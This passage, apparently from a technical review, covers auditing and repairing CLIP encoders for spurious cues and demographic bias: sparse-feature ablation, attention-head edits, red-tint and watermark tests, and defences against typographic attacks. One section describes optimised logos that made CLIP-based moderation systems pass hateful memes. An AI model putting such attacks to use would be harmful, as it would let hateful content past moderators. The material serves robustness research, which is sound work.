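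The relaxed rule helped more, but less reliably. In six of the 36 combinations, worst-group accuracy fell on the test images, in one case to 19.16%, even though Joseph and colleagues had chosen the thresholds to help that group on the validation images. The best result, 36.60%, is still below the 50% expected from guessing, so the background still causes the repaired encoder to misclassify most images in that group.

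### Why the background resists removal

Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse cues such as land and water are easiest to separate in early layers, before they mix with other features, while local cues such as blond hair are easier to separate in later layers. This fits their best layers, which were 2 and 5 for Waterbirds and 7 to 9 for CelebA. But it doesn't explain why the gains on Waterbirds were so small even at the best layer.

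One likely reason is that the background affects the image vector almost as much as the class does. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on UrbanCars, a benchmark of vehicle images with two cues, the background and a nearby object. Two images of the same class on the same background had a mean cosine similarity of 0.630. Changing only the background lowered it to 0.589, and changing only the class lowered it to 0.584. An edit has to remove the background difference without damaging the class difference.

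The selection rule makes this harder because it doesn't account for the class. Mertia and colleagues used a version of Waterbirds in which 5% of the backgrounds conflict with the bird. Suppose half the birds are water birds, and a feature for webbed feet activates at 1 on all of them and 0 on land birds. Its mean activation is 0.95 on water backgrounds and 0.05 on land backgrounds, a gap of 0.90. A feature for water itself has a gap of 1. A threshold low enough to select weaker water features will also select the webbed-feet feature, and switching that off makes water birds harder to recognise.

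CelebA has less of this problem. Most of the blond people are women, but so are about half of the others, so a feature for female faces has a gap of less than 0.5. Auditors could improve the rule by comparing images with and without the cue within each class, which would give the webbed-feet feature a gap of zero.

The background may also be the wrong thing to remove. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied the attention heads of OpenCLIP's image encoders without a sparse dictionary. They compared the heads' contributions when the model was wrong and when it was right, using images whose background conflicted with the bird. Some of the heads they found encoded the association between the background and the bird, while others encoded the background itself. Ablating the background heads greatly reduced the model's ability to name the background, but ablating the association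 heads reduced it much less.

Joseph and colleagues used a rule that identifies features that represent the background itself, which other tasks may need. If the rule misses some of the relevant features, the model can still use the association through them.

Yeo and colleagues set the association heads to their average output and strengthened class-related directions in other heads. On ViT-B/16, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 49.7% to 73.3%, mostly because of the strengthening step. The repair transferred poorly to CounterAnimal, a benchmark with many kinds of animal, where ablating the same heads raised accuracy on the hard images only from 54.8% to 55.2%. We can't tell from these figures whether heads are better units to edit than sparse features, because the encoders differ and the starting accuracy here was much higher.

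### Editing the class descriptions instead

Researchers can also use a sparse dictionary to edit the text vectors. Mertia and colleagues tested one way to do this, a variant of the SEM (Sparse Embedding Modulation) method that Guimard and colleagues published in 2026. The user doesn't have to name a cue. The variant compares how features respond to 328 neutral captions and to ten paraphrases of each class name. It suppresses features that respond no more to the paraphrases than to the captions, because they probably have little to do with the class.

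Mertia and colleagues ran this variant on four benchmarks with ViT-L/14 encoders. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the edit.

| Benchmark | Class | Cue | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | bird type | background | 86.2 → 83.2 | 39.6 → 52.3 |
| BFFHQ | age | gender | 70.7 → 92.0 | 37.6 → 88.4 |
| BAR | action | place | 96.5 → 95.1 | 74.7 → 66.2 |
| UrbanCars | vehicle type | background and nearby object | 50.0 → 78.6 | 0.0 → 61.3 |

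The background again proved harder to remove than a cue on a face. The loss on BAR may have occurred because a place such as a swimming pool is part of what people mean by an action such as diving, so removing it from the description also weakens the class. Mertia and colleagues tuned SEM's settings, but they were comparing it with a method of their own, so an independent test would be useful. SEM also leaves the image encoder unchanged, so a classifier trained directly on the image vectors would have the same fault as before.

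UrbanCars also shows that removing two overlapping cues can lower a classifier's worst-group accuracy. Mertia and colleagues tested PRISM, which uses a language model to guess the likely cues and then removes the matching directions from the image vectors. A linear classifier trained on unedited vectors had a worst-group accuracy of 38.71%. With PRISM, this fell to 3.23%, or to 17.74% when the researchers supplied the two true cues.

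The directions for the two cues had a cosine similarity of 0.58. Projecting the first direction out of the second leaves $\sqrt{1 - 0.58^2} \approx 0.81$ of the second's length, so most of the second cue remains and the classifier can rely on it more heavily. Mertia and colleagues also suspect that removing several directions removes information about the class. An auditor who switches off sparse features for one cue should therefore measure the effect on every other known cue.

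### What the hair-colour test leaves out

In the CelebA test by Joseph and colleagues, CLIP classifies people in pictures by gender, and hair colour is the spurious cue. A better score means that CLIP recognises more blond men as men. The test reveals little about social bias, such as whether CLIP associates women with low-paid jobs or a racial group with crime.

Other researchers reverse the task, classifying hair colour and treating gender as the cue. Yeo and colleagues left CelebA out of their evaluation because they found no significant gender bias there in zero-shot CLIP, but they found large biases on GenderBias-VL, a set of generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations. For the ten most biased occupations, ViT-B/16's accuracy differed between men and women by an average of 74.0 percentage points.

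To measure associations in image search, researchers use a neutral query, such as "a photo of a CEO", and count who appears in the top results. They often search FairFace, a collection of faces with labels for gender, age and race. A common measure is MaxSkew:

$$\mathrm{MaxSkew@}k = \max_{g}\; \ln\frac{r_{g,k}}{p_g}$$

Here $r_{g,k}$ is the share of group $g$ among the top $k$ images, and $p_g$ is the share it should have, often the same for every group. If 700 of the top 1,000 faces are men and the target is half, MaxSkew is $\ln(0.7/0.5) \approx 0.336$. Papers often multiply this by 100, which gives 33.6 in this example, 21.5 with 620 men, and 0 with an even split.

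MaxSkew can be low because an edit destroyed the image vectors. The search would then return random faces, and random samples from a balanced collection have almost no skew. MaxSkew is therefore informative only alongside a measure of whether the search still finds what the user asked for.

Auditors can also test labels directly. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier audit in which CLIP associated the word "white" with white people less strongly than it associated other racial labels with the groups they name.

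### Detecting gender associations with sparse features

In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) used an SAE to examine a gender classifier they had trained on CLIP's image vectors of CelebA faces. They trained the SAE at several levels of sparsity at once. With only a few features active, it has to capture the main content of the image, and with more it can add detail. They automatically named features by matching them to words, and about 140 names passed their checks.

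Activation statistics linked the "bearded" feature to male predictions, "blonde" to female ones and "glasses" weakly to male ones. To check these links, Zaigrajew and colleagues increased each feature's activation in example photographs of a woman and a man, converted the result back into a CLIP vector and reran the classifier. The predictions moved in the expected directions and then levelled off.

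Of these three associations, glasses are the clearest candidate for a shortcut, since a beard is fairly good evidence of gender. The intervention shows that the classifier can respond to these features, but two example faces aren't enough to show how often the features cause mistakes. Zaigrajew and colleagues don't test a fix. They also found the associations in a classifier they trained, and zero-shot CLIP may weight the same features differently.

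### Removing gender, age and race features

An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, went further and switched off features associated with demographic groups. They trained SAEs on the output of CLIP's last layer for face images without demographic labels, and used labels only to choose the features. For each group, such as women, they kept features that were active on at least 90% of the group's images but on fewer than 90% of the images in every other group. They then selected the feature with the highest mean activation.

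After setting the chosen features to zero, they blended the SAE's reconstruction $\hat v$ with the original vector $v$:

$$v' = \alpha\,\hat v + (1-\alpha)\,v$$

Editing only the image encoder of ViT-B/16, with $\alpha = 0.6$, reduced gender MaxSkew on FairFace (multiplied by 100) from 33.5 to 21.5 for occupations, roughly a change from a 70:30 split to 62:38. MaxSkew fell from 21.9 to 14.2 for adjectives but hardly changed for activities (19.8 and 20.0). Accuracy on ImageNette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, fell from 99.5% to 97.5%.

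As a control, An and colleagues also switched off random features instead of the gender features. When they used the SAE's reconstruction alone ($\alpha = 1$), gender skew was 10.6 with random features off and 10.5 with gender features off, so almost all the improvement came from passing the vector through the SAE. ImageNette accuracy fell to 59.1% at this setting, probably because an SAE trained on faces reconstructs other images poorly. Some of the fall in skew may just reflect lost information.

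The selection rule may explain why the gender features did no better than random ones. A feature that is active on 91% of women and 89% of men would pass, although it barely distinguishes them.

The evidence for age and race is better. At the same setting, age features reduced age skew to 72.7, compared with 90.1 for random features. Race features reduced racial skew to 43.5, compared with 57.6. This means the most over-represented racial group appeared about 1.5 times as often as it should have with race features, and about 1.8 times with random features. With the milder blend, the advantage over random features was smaller, with skews of 83.2 against 95.8 for age and 55.8 against 61.0 for race.

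Switching off features for one attribute also changed skew in others. Switching off age features at full strength reduced gender skew to 9.2, more than switching off gender features did, but raised racial skew from 57.6 to 63.0. An and colleagues found that 40% of their 25 age features were skewed by gender. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* also reports that removing gender bias doesn't necessarily remove racial bias. Measuring only the attribute a repair targets could therefore miss new bias in another.

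Auditors also need to know whether the fault is in the image encoder or the text encoder. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) reports that debiasing only CLIP's image encoder eliminated the measured gender gap in one test and reduced it to 0.08 in another, almost the same result as debiasing the whole model. But An and colleagues found that on ViT-B/16, editing the text encoder reduced skew more, to 7.1 for adjectives and 16.2 for occupations. On the larger ViT-L/14, editing the images worked better.

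These findings don't necessarily conflict. CLIP ranks images by their cosine similarity to the query, so if the query has no gender component, the gender component of the images has little influence on the ranking. A successful edit to the text may therefore compensate for a bias in the image encoder without removing it.

### Deleting a feature that represents more than gender

In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) measured how much removing gender features damages the recognition of hair colour. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on CLIP ViT-B/16 vectors of about 37 million images. They selected the 16 features whose activations differed most between men and women as the gender features, then compared several ways of removing them.

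The table shows the results on CelebA. MaxSkew and KL divergence both measure how much the gender shares in the top 500 search results differ from those in the dataset, so lower is better. The last column is the AUC for recognising hair colour in the worst group.

| Edit to the image vector | MaxSkew | KL divergence | Hair colour, worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.294 | 0.114 | 0.755 |
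| Subtract the 16 features | 0.263 | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Project out the directions that detect them | 0.235 | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Project out one combined gender direction | 0.261 | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Subtracting the features, the standard SAE repair, left the model almost unable to recognise hair colour in the worst group. It also improved the balance of the search results only slightly, as the more over-represented gender went from about 1.34 to 1.30 times its share in the dataset. The choice of features also mattered a great deal. When Bărbălau and colleagues chose them with a linear classifier instead, subtraction nearly doubled MaxSkew to 0.574, and the AUC was still only 0.521.

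They attribute the damage to the SAE having no pure "male" or "female" features, only mixtures such as "human and male". The human part includes traits such as hair, so deleting the feature also deletes those traits. An and colleagues found a similar mixture in an SAE trained on CelebA, where a feature for women also represented a hairstyle.

A two-dimensional example shows how a combined direction avoids this. Suppose the first coordinate represents human traits and the second represents gender, so that the "male" feature points along $(1, 1)$ and the "female" feature along $(1, -1)$. Projecting out both directions removes human traits along with gender. Projecting out only their difference, $(0, 2)$, removes gender and leaves human traits intact. Bărbălau and colleagues estimate such a difference by training a classifier to predict gender from the 16 features and using its weights to combine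 the features' directions.

The combined direction preserves hair colour but removes less of the bias, with a KL divergence more than twice that of the full projection. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) similarly argues that projecting out a whole subspace of CLIP's vectors removes bias more thoroughly than editing single raw dimensions. The CelebA results suggest that this projection can harm another task when the subspace also contains information that the task needs.

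BendVLM, which adjusts each text query to be equally close to reference images of both genders, reduced the bias much further, to a KL divergence of 0.019 on CelebA. Combining it with the sparse-feature edit reduced the divergence to 0.010.

### When the demographic feature is needed

A search for "a doctor" should probably not favour men, but a search for "a female doctor" should return women. An edit to the image vectors affects both searches, because search systems usually compute the vectors once and store them. If the edit removes gender, less information is available for the second search. The same edit would ruin performance on the CelebA task that Joseph and colleagues used, where the correct label is the person's gender.

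The usual accuracy tests don't reveal this harm. None of ImageNette's ten classes, which include churches and golf balls, requires the model to recognise a person's gender, age or race. The hair-colour test is more useful because it measures a trait of the same faces, but none of its queries name a gender.

In attention heads, Yeo and colleagues could separate a background cue from its association with the class, but for gender the two overlapped entirely. Ablating heads in ViT-B/16 reduced the average accuracy gap for the ten most biased occupations from 74.0 to 10.0 points, but those heads also represent gender. They suggest that gender is harder to separate because it takes up less of the picture than a background does.

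Methods that edit the text can adapt the edit to the query. Bărbălau and colleagues describe a method by Berg and colleagues that adds vectors to the start of the query and trains them to suppress an attribute only when the query doesn't mention it. SANER also edits only neutral descriptions. In An and colleagues' comparison on ViT-B/16, it had a lower gender skew for adjectives than their own image-side edit, 8.9 against 14.2. A sparse-feature repair could do the same by storing both the original and edited image vectors and using the edited ones only for neutral queries. To test this, an auditor would need to measure how balanced the results are for "a doctor" and how accurate they are for "a female doctor" and "a male doctor".

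## Colour casts and watermarks tested by editing the image

A few lines of code can redden a picture or stamp a watermark on it, whereas it is hard to change only a person's gender in a photograph. An auditor can run the unmodified model on the original and edited images, and if the prediction changes, the model responds to the edit. This test works even if the dictionary has no good feature for the cue, though sparse features are useful for suggesting which edit to try.

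### A red tint and a melanoma classifier

In their melanoma study, Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish melanoma from other conditions, using image vectors from WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions. The training set had 3,629 melanoma images from the ISIC 2019 collection and 4,000 images of other lesions. They also trained an SAE on lesion images and ranked its features by attribution, as in their screening of ImageNet classes. Two of the most influential features responded to red or pink backgrounds, with mean relevances of 4.9% and 2.8%.

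To test whether the classifier relied on redness, they doubled the red value of every pixel, capping it at the maximum. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard errors below 2.4 points.

| Images | Original | Red doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 80.5 | 59.9 |
| Non-melanoma | 68.1 | 82.8 |

The share of melanomas that the classifier missed rose from 19.5% to 40.1%. The average of the two accuracies fell only from 74.3% to 71.4%, so an auditor who looked only at that average would have missed most of the problem.

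The edit seems to shift all scores towards "non-melanoma". If the scores in each group follow normal distributions with the same spread, these accuracies imply an AUC of about 0.83 before the edit and 0.80 after it, so the ranking of the images barely changed. A clinic whose camera tints every picture equally could correct most of the error by moving the decision threshold, but this would not work for a collection with mixed tints.

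The two features together account for less than 8% of the relevance, but that figure is an average over ordinary photographs. Doubling the red channel probably adds far more red than most of those photographs contain, so the features could have a larger effect on the edited images. Images near the threshold also need only a small change to cross it.

The edit reddens the lesion as well as the skin around it, which is the test's main weakness. Redness in the lesion can be a real sign of disease, since some melanomas lack dark pigment and look pink or red. The cap on pixel values may also erase detail. If the skin has a red value of 0.80 and the lesion 0.45, doubling gives 1.00 and 0.90, so their difference shrinks from 0.35 to 0.10. Reddening only the surrounding skin, and then only the lesion, would separate these effects.

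Auditors also can't assume which way a tint will shift a classifier's predictions. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues audited a VGG-16 with SemanticLens and found that a red tint made it less accurate on non-melanoma images, the opposite of the result here.

### Retraining the classifier

Dreyer and colleagues repaired the classifier by making redness useless as evidence during training:

1. From the non-melanoma images, they took one set in which the red feature was strongly active (above 2.5) and another in which it was weak (below 1.0). The feature's mean activation was 1.17, with a standard deviation of 0.65.
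2. They subtracted the average vector of the second set from that of the first. The result, $u_{\text{red}}$, is the direction in which red images differ from the others.
3. They trained a new classifier on vectors shifted by a random amount along this direction.

The shift is

$$x' = x + \alpha\,(p - 0.5)\,u_{\text{red}}$$

where $x$ is the original vector, $p$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiment. Each vector therefore moves by up to a quarter of the difference between the two sets, in either direction.

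A linear classifier gives each image the score $w \cdot x + b$, so the shift changes the score by a random multiple of $w \cdot u_{\text{red}}$. The effect on training is easiest to see with a squared error, where $y$ is the correct label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w \cdot x' + b - y)^2\big] = (w \cdot x + b - y)^2 + \frac{\alpha^2}{12}\,(w \cdot u_{\text{red}})^2$$

The last term penalises any weight the classifier puts on the red direction. Dreyer and colleagues used logistic regression, which has a different loss, but the noise affects it in much the same way.

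Doubling the red channel reduced melanoma accuracy by 20.6 ± 2.1 percentage points before retraining and by 5.1 ± 2.0 points after. Larger values of $\alpha$ made the classifier more resistant. The retrained classifier received the same edited images, so erased detail probably explains little of the original drop in accuracy.

The repair did not change the encoder, WhyLesion-CLIP, so another classifier trained on its vectors in the ordinary way may have the same fault. The sparse feature was used only to sort images into two sets, and sorting them by the average red value of their pixels might have worked about as well. Either way, $u_{\text{red}}$ includes anything else that differs between the sets, such as the camera or the clinic.

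After retraining, the red feature counts as evidence for melanoma instead of against it. Dreyer and colleagues consider this valid if the feature responds specifically to red in the lesion, but their SAE can't show where in the picture the red is. If the feature still responds to the background, retraining has replaced one shortcut with a weaker one that has the opposite effect.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) also found that retraining the last layer can be enough. For a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on bird photographs in which both the background and a semi-transparent "© PHOTOSTOCK" watermark predicted the label, retraining only the last layer recovered most of the improvement from the full repair. Zero-shot CLIP has no such layer, so the auditor would have to change the text vectors or the image encoder instead.

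The same experiment included a deliberately bad edit, which pasted in a bird of the other class but kept the old label. The automatic procedure flagged this edit as a shortcut, along with the background and the watermark, even though a good classifier should change its answer when the bird changes. A person therefore has to decide which edits leave the correct answer unchanged, and a dermatologist should probably make that decision for a reddened lesion.

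### Watermarks on cartons

The best-known watermark shortcut comes from ImageNet, where many photographs of cartons have Chinese characters across the middle. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a VGG-16 that used these characters to recognise the carton class. The photographs often also have a web domain or a time stamp in the bottom right corner, so removing the characters doesn't remove every artefact.

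Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma*, built a test set called ImageNet-W from the observation and found that the watermark affected nearly every modern vision model, including large foundation models. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2024), in *SLANT*, note that CLIP was among the models that used the watermark as a cue for cartons.

In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) stamped seven random characters on each of 998 ImageNet images and measured how well each class score separated the stamped images from the originals. They tested 20 networks trained on ImageNet, none of them CLIP. Chinese characters had the strongest effect and raised the scores of classes unrelated to writing, such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to them. Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits mainly raised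 the scores of classes that normally contain text, such as "web site" and "book jacket".

A watermark can also cause false positives without being necessary for correct answers. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) reports that adding an "iStockphoto" watermark made an ImageNet classifier mislabel more pictures as Granny Smith apples but did not change how many real ones it missed. Testing the watermark only on photographs of these apples would not have revealed the problem.

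Bykov and colleagues tested a repair on DenseNet-161, another convolutional network. They ranked the units just before the output by their sensitivity to Chinese watermarks, dropped the most sensitive ones and trained a new last layer to classify a different set of photographs. Dropping 0.5% of the units greatly reduced the new classifier's dependence on watermarks, and dropping up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy.

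### A logo on every truck

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on CLIP. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the paper as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

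Kauffmann and colleagues first asked why CLIP gives two pictures similar vectors. Their method, BiLRP, starts from the product of the two vectors and traces it back to pairs of regions, one in each picture. For two photographs of garbage trucks, much of the similarity came from a text logo in the lower left corner of each.

They then trained linear classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck, and pasted a similar logo into all 400 test images. The accuracy of the classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, a net drop of 18 correct images. In 43 of its 78 errors on the edited images, it classified another kind of truck as a garbage truck.

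A supervised network lost only 0.6 points after the same edit. SimCLR lost 0.3 points and Barlow Twins lost none, and both learn from images without captions. All four models used the ResNet-50 design, so CLIP's sensitivity to the logo probably comes from its training on captions. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because CLIP also learned from different images.

To repair CLIP's encoder, Kauffmann and colleagues removed the early-layer feature maps that reacted most to text. Each feature map holds one filter's responses across the image. The table gives the truck accuracy in percent.

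| Feature maps removed | Original images | Images with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| 1 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| 2 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| 5 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| 10 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| 20 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

Removing five to ten maps eliminated nearly all of the loss without measurably harming the classifier, while removing 20 damaged it. This targeted repair inside a CLIP encoder works when the cue is added to the picture, and it needed no sparse dictionary. But it was tested on only one kind of logo and eight classes. Kauffmann and colleagues report no accuracy for the edited encoder on other tasks, such as recognising shop signs, where the same filters could be useful. The encoder is also a ResNet, and a vision transformer has no equivalent early filters to remove.

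Their medical example has weaker support. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on X-ray vectors from PubMedCLIP, a CLIP model adapted to radiology. It classified every test image from one source correctly, but labelled 40% of the COVID-negative images from a second, more varied source as COVID-19 (ten of 25, going by the size of the test set). BiLRP showed that annotations printed on the X-rays accounted for much of the similarity between positive cases. They did not erase the annotations to see whether the errors disappeared, so other differences between the sources might also have contributed.

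*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) uses a cleaner test on X-rays. It stamps a symbol for each diagnosis on the training images, usually matching the label. It then uses two test sets, one with the symbol on every positive image and the other with the symbol on every negative image. A classifier that relies on the symbol does very well on the first set and very badly on the second. Learning from images and text reduced this reliance. The truck result seems to be the opposite, probably because captions often repeat words in the picture but give a model no obvious reason to notice an arbitrary symbol.

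### Texture or words

CLIP may respond to a watermark's appearance, such as grey strokes across the middle of the picture, or it may read the words. The difference matters for a repair because removing a feature for semi-transparent strokes should do little harm, while removing the ability to read would harm any task that depends on text.

Bykov and colleagues used random strings of characters, so the networks in their test could not have responded to the characters' meaning. When a Chinese watermark misleads OpenAI's original CLIP, the model is also more likely to be responding to the characters' appearance than to their meaning, because Goh and colleagues found no word outside the Latin alphabet that the model mapped to its meaning. This may not hold for newer CLIP models trained on captions in many languages.

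Some logos mislead CLIP through colour alone. Qraitem and colleagues collected about 87,000 logos from web images and pasted each into the top left corner of test pictures. They ranked the logos by the share of pictures that CLIP then assigned to a chosen class, and inspected the top 50. For "traffic light", they found logos that had the colours of a traffic light but didn't depict one. With one of these in the corner, CLIP classified a parking meter as a traffic light. Other logos led moderation systems built on CLIP to pass hateful memes as harmless, though they had no clear connection with harmlessness. With several logos in the corners, two of the three systems detected almost no hateful memes. These logos were the most effective of tens of thousands, so an ordinary logo would probably do less damage.

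The cause in the truck experiment is still unclear. The effective filters were in an early layer, where units usually respond to strokes and edges, but CLIP also needs strokes to read text. A few more edits could settle the question.

| Edit to the watermark | If CLIP responds to the appearance | If CLIP reads the words |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the letters | Effect remains | Effect mostly disappears |
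| Print another word in the same style | Effect remains on the same class | Effect moves to a class related to the new word |
| Print the same word in a very different style | Effect weakens | Effect remains |

Typographic attacks are the extreme case of reading.

Qraitem and colleagues also tested two repairs that don't change the encoder. The first averages the scores over ten crops of the picture. If a logo adds 0.10 to a class score but appears in only two of the crops, the average rises by 0.02. The second uses a separate model to find logos and cover them. Covering the logos worked better on memes, because cropping also cut off words that made a meme hateful. In some cases, a significant gap remained with either method.

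### The untested watermark feature

Dreyer and colleagues found watermark and logo features in CLIP's ViT-L/14 but report no test of switching them off. A literature search found no study that isolates a sparse watermark feature in CLIP, ablates it and tests the edited encoder on watermarked pictures.

The experiment should be simpler than the background tests on Waterbirds. The selection rule that Joseph and colleagues used there can also pick up features of the bird. With a watermark, the auditor can compare each photograph with a stamped copy of itself, and features of the object drop out because they are about equally active in both. The watermark's effect on class $t$ is then

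$$E(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y(x_i^{w}, t) - y(x_i, t)\,\big]$$

where $x_i$ is a photograph without the watermark, $x_i^{w}$ is its stamped copy and $y$ is the cosine similarity with the class name. Suppose, as an invented example, that stamping raises the score for "carton" by 0.030 on average. If it raises the score by only 0.012 with the feature switched off, the ablation has removed 60% of the effect. The rest must travel through other features or the error term. The auditor would also need to measure accuracy on unstamped pictures and repeat the test with watermarks that played no part in choosing the feature.

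Success with one watermark would still leave other cues to check. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that tests of this kind mainly confirm that a model avoids a known shortcut. It also warns that removing one shortcut can lead the model to exploit another. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, training the network to ignore only the watermark lowered its score on the background test from 91.9 to 86.2. For cartons, the natural next things to edit are the web domain and the time stamp in the corner.

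## Locating text reading in attention heads without a sparse dictionary

Auditors can defend CLIP against typographic attacks without training a sparse dictionary. They can change the class names, change the encoder's weights, or switch off the few attention heads that carry information about written words to the class token. A repair based on sparse features should at least match these methods on the same images, since it also requires training a dictionary.

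### The test images

Researchers mostly use four test sets. Three contain photographs of objects with a handwritten note attached, and the fourth has text pasted in by a program.

| Test set | Size | How the wrong word gets into the picture |
|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 1,000 photographs, 100 kinds of object | real note |
| PAINT set | 110 photographs | real note |
| Materzyńska set | 171 or 180 photographs | real note |
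| Typographic ImageNet-100 | altered copies of ImageNet-100 photographs | pasted text |

Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, made RTA-100 because the existing sets were too small. They wrote the name of a different object on a coloured tag, for example "pen" on a tag for a frisbee, and photographed the result from 10 centimetres to 2 metres away. The smaller sets come from Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (the PAINT set), and from Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*. Each photograph in the PAINT set accounts for 0.9 percentage points, so a five-point lead is only five or six photographs.

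Azuma and Matsui count 171 photographs in the Materzyńska set, while Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues count 180 in *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*. The percentages in each paper are consistent with its own count, so the two groups probably used slightly different versions of the set.

A program makes typographic ImageNet-100 by pasting the name of a random wrong class at a random place in each picture. Many class names are weak attacks, so this set is a milder test than one built from words known to fool CLIP.

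### Changing the weights or the class names

Ilharco and colleagues call their method PAINT. They first fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on photographs with wrong class names pasted in, which teaches it to ignore the text but can damage its other abilities. They then mixed the old and new weights:

$$\theta_{\text{patched}} = (1-\beta)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \beta\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

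If fine-tuning moves one weight from 0.20 to 0.30 and $\beta$ is 0.35, the patched weight is 0.235. They chose $\beta$ by testing the mixtures on held-out images. With ViT-L/14, accuracy on the 110 real photographs rose by 41 points, although the text in the training images was all pasted on and the classes were different. ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point.

Azuma and Matsui left both encoders alone and changed the text. Their Defense-Prefix is a single learned word vector placed before the class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". Training uses pairs of pictures, an original $I$ and a copy $\bar I$ with a wrong word pasted in, and minimises

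$$L = -\log p_{\text{DP}}(y \mid \bar I) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid I)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{DP}}(\cdot \mid I)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the true class, $p$ gives the class probabilities with ordinary class names, and $p_{\text{DP}}$ gives them with the prefix added. The first term rewards predicting the true class despite the pasted word. The second, a KL divergence, keeps the prefix from changing predictions on ordinary pictures. Without this second term, average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets fell from 60.9% to 55.4%.

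On ViT-B/32, Azuma and Matsui compared the defences, including a linear map that Materzyńska and colleagues had trained to separate spelling from visual content in CLIP's output. The table gives mean accuracy in percent.

| Defence | Ordinary images, ten sets | Pasted text, ten sets | Real notes, three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 34.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear map | 49.5 | 37.4 | 63.6 |
| PAINT | 59.6 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
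| Defense-Prefix | 60.9 | 44.2 | 64.5 |

PAINT performs best on pasted text but worst on real notes. *SCAM* found that pasted words mislead CLIP about as much as real ones, but a defence can evidently work better against one than the other. Azuma and Matsui trained the PAINT model themselves, and it gained only eight points on the PAINT photographs, compared with the original 41. Their smaller encoder may explain the difference, since Ilharco and colleagues found that larger encoders are both easier to fool and easier to patch.

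Unlike PAINT, Defense-Prefix works with image vectors that are already stored. PAINT changes the image encoder, so the owner of a large collection has to recompute every vector. But like other edits to the class descriptions, Defense-Prefix doesn't help a classifier trained directly on the image vectors.

### When the word reaches the class token

None of these defences shows how the encoder reads text. To find the components responsible, Hufe and colleagues trained linear probes on the class token's activations at each layer, one to predict the object in a typographic ImageNet-100 image and another to predict the word pasted on it. They tested five sizes of OpenCLIP encoder, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG.

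The object probe's accuracy improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe's accuracy stayed low through the early layers, then rose abruptly in the second half of the encoder, exceeding 99% at the last layer in all five models. Attention blocks raised the accuracy of both probes, while MLP blocks tended to lower it.

The probes examine only the class token, so they don't show where CLIP recognises the letters. The patch tokens may contain the word several layers earlier.

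### Scoring heads and shifting their attention

To find the heads that fetch the word, Hufe and colleagues added text at the bottom centre of 10,000 photographs that originally contained little or none. Because the text is always in the same place, they know which patches contain it. A head's typographic attention score is the share of the class token's attention to patches that falls on the text, averaged over the images:

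$$T = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A^{*}_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A^{*}_t(x)}$$

$D$ is the set of images and $A^{*}_t(x)$ is the class token's attention to patch $t$. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 21%. In ViT-B, the mean over all heads was 27%, but a few heads, all in the second half of the encoder, scored about three times the mean. The word probe began to improve only after the layers that contain these heads.

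A head could attend to text without affecting the prediction, so Hufe and colleagues also intervened. Each head divides the class token's attention between the patches and the class token itself. They fixed the class token's share at $\alpha$ and rescaled the rest:

$$A^{\alpha} = \left[\;\alpha,\;\; (1-\alpha)\,\frac{A^{*}}{\sum_t A^{*}_t}\;\right]$$

Here is an invented example with five tokens, the class token and four patches, one of which contains the word.

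| Setting | Class token | Patch with the word | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| α = 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| α = 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| α = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Originally, 0.80 of the attention goes to patches. At α = 0.6 only 0.40 remains for them, so every patch weight is halved. The word's share of the patch attention is still one half, which is also this head's typographic attention score. (One figure caption in the paper defines α the other way round.)

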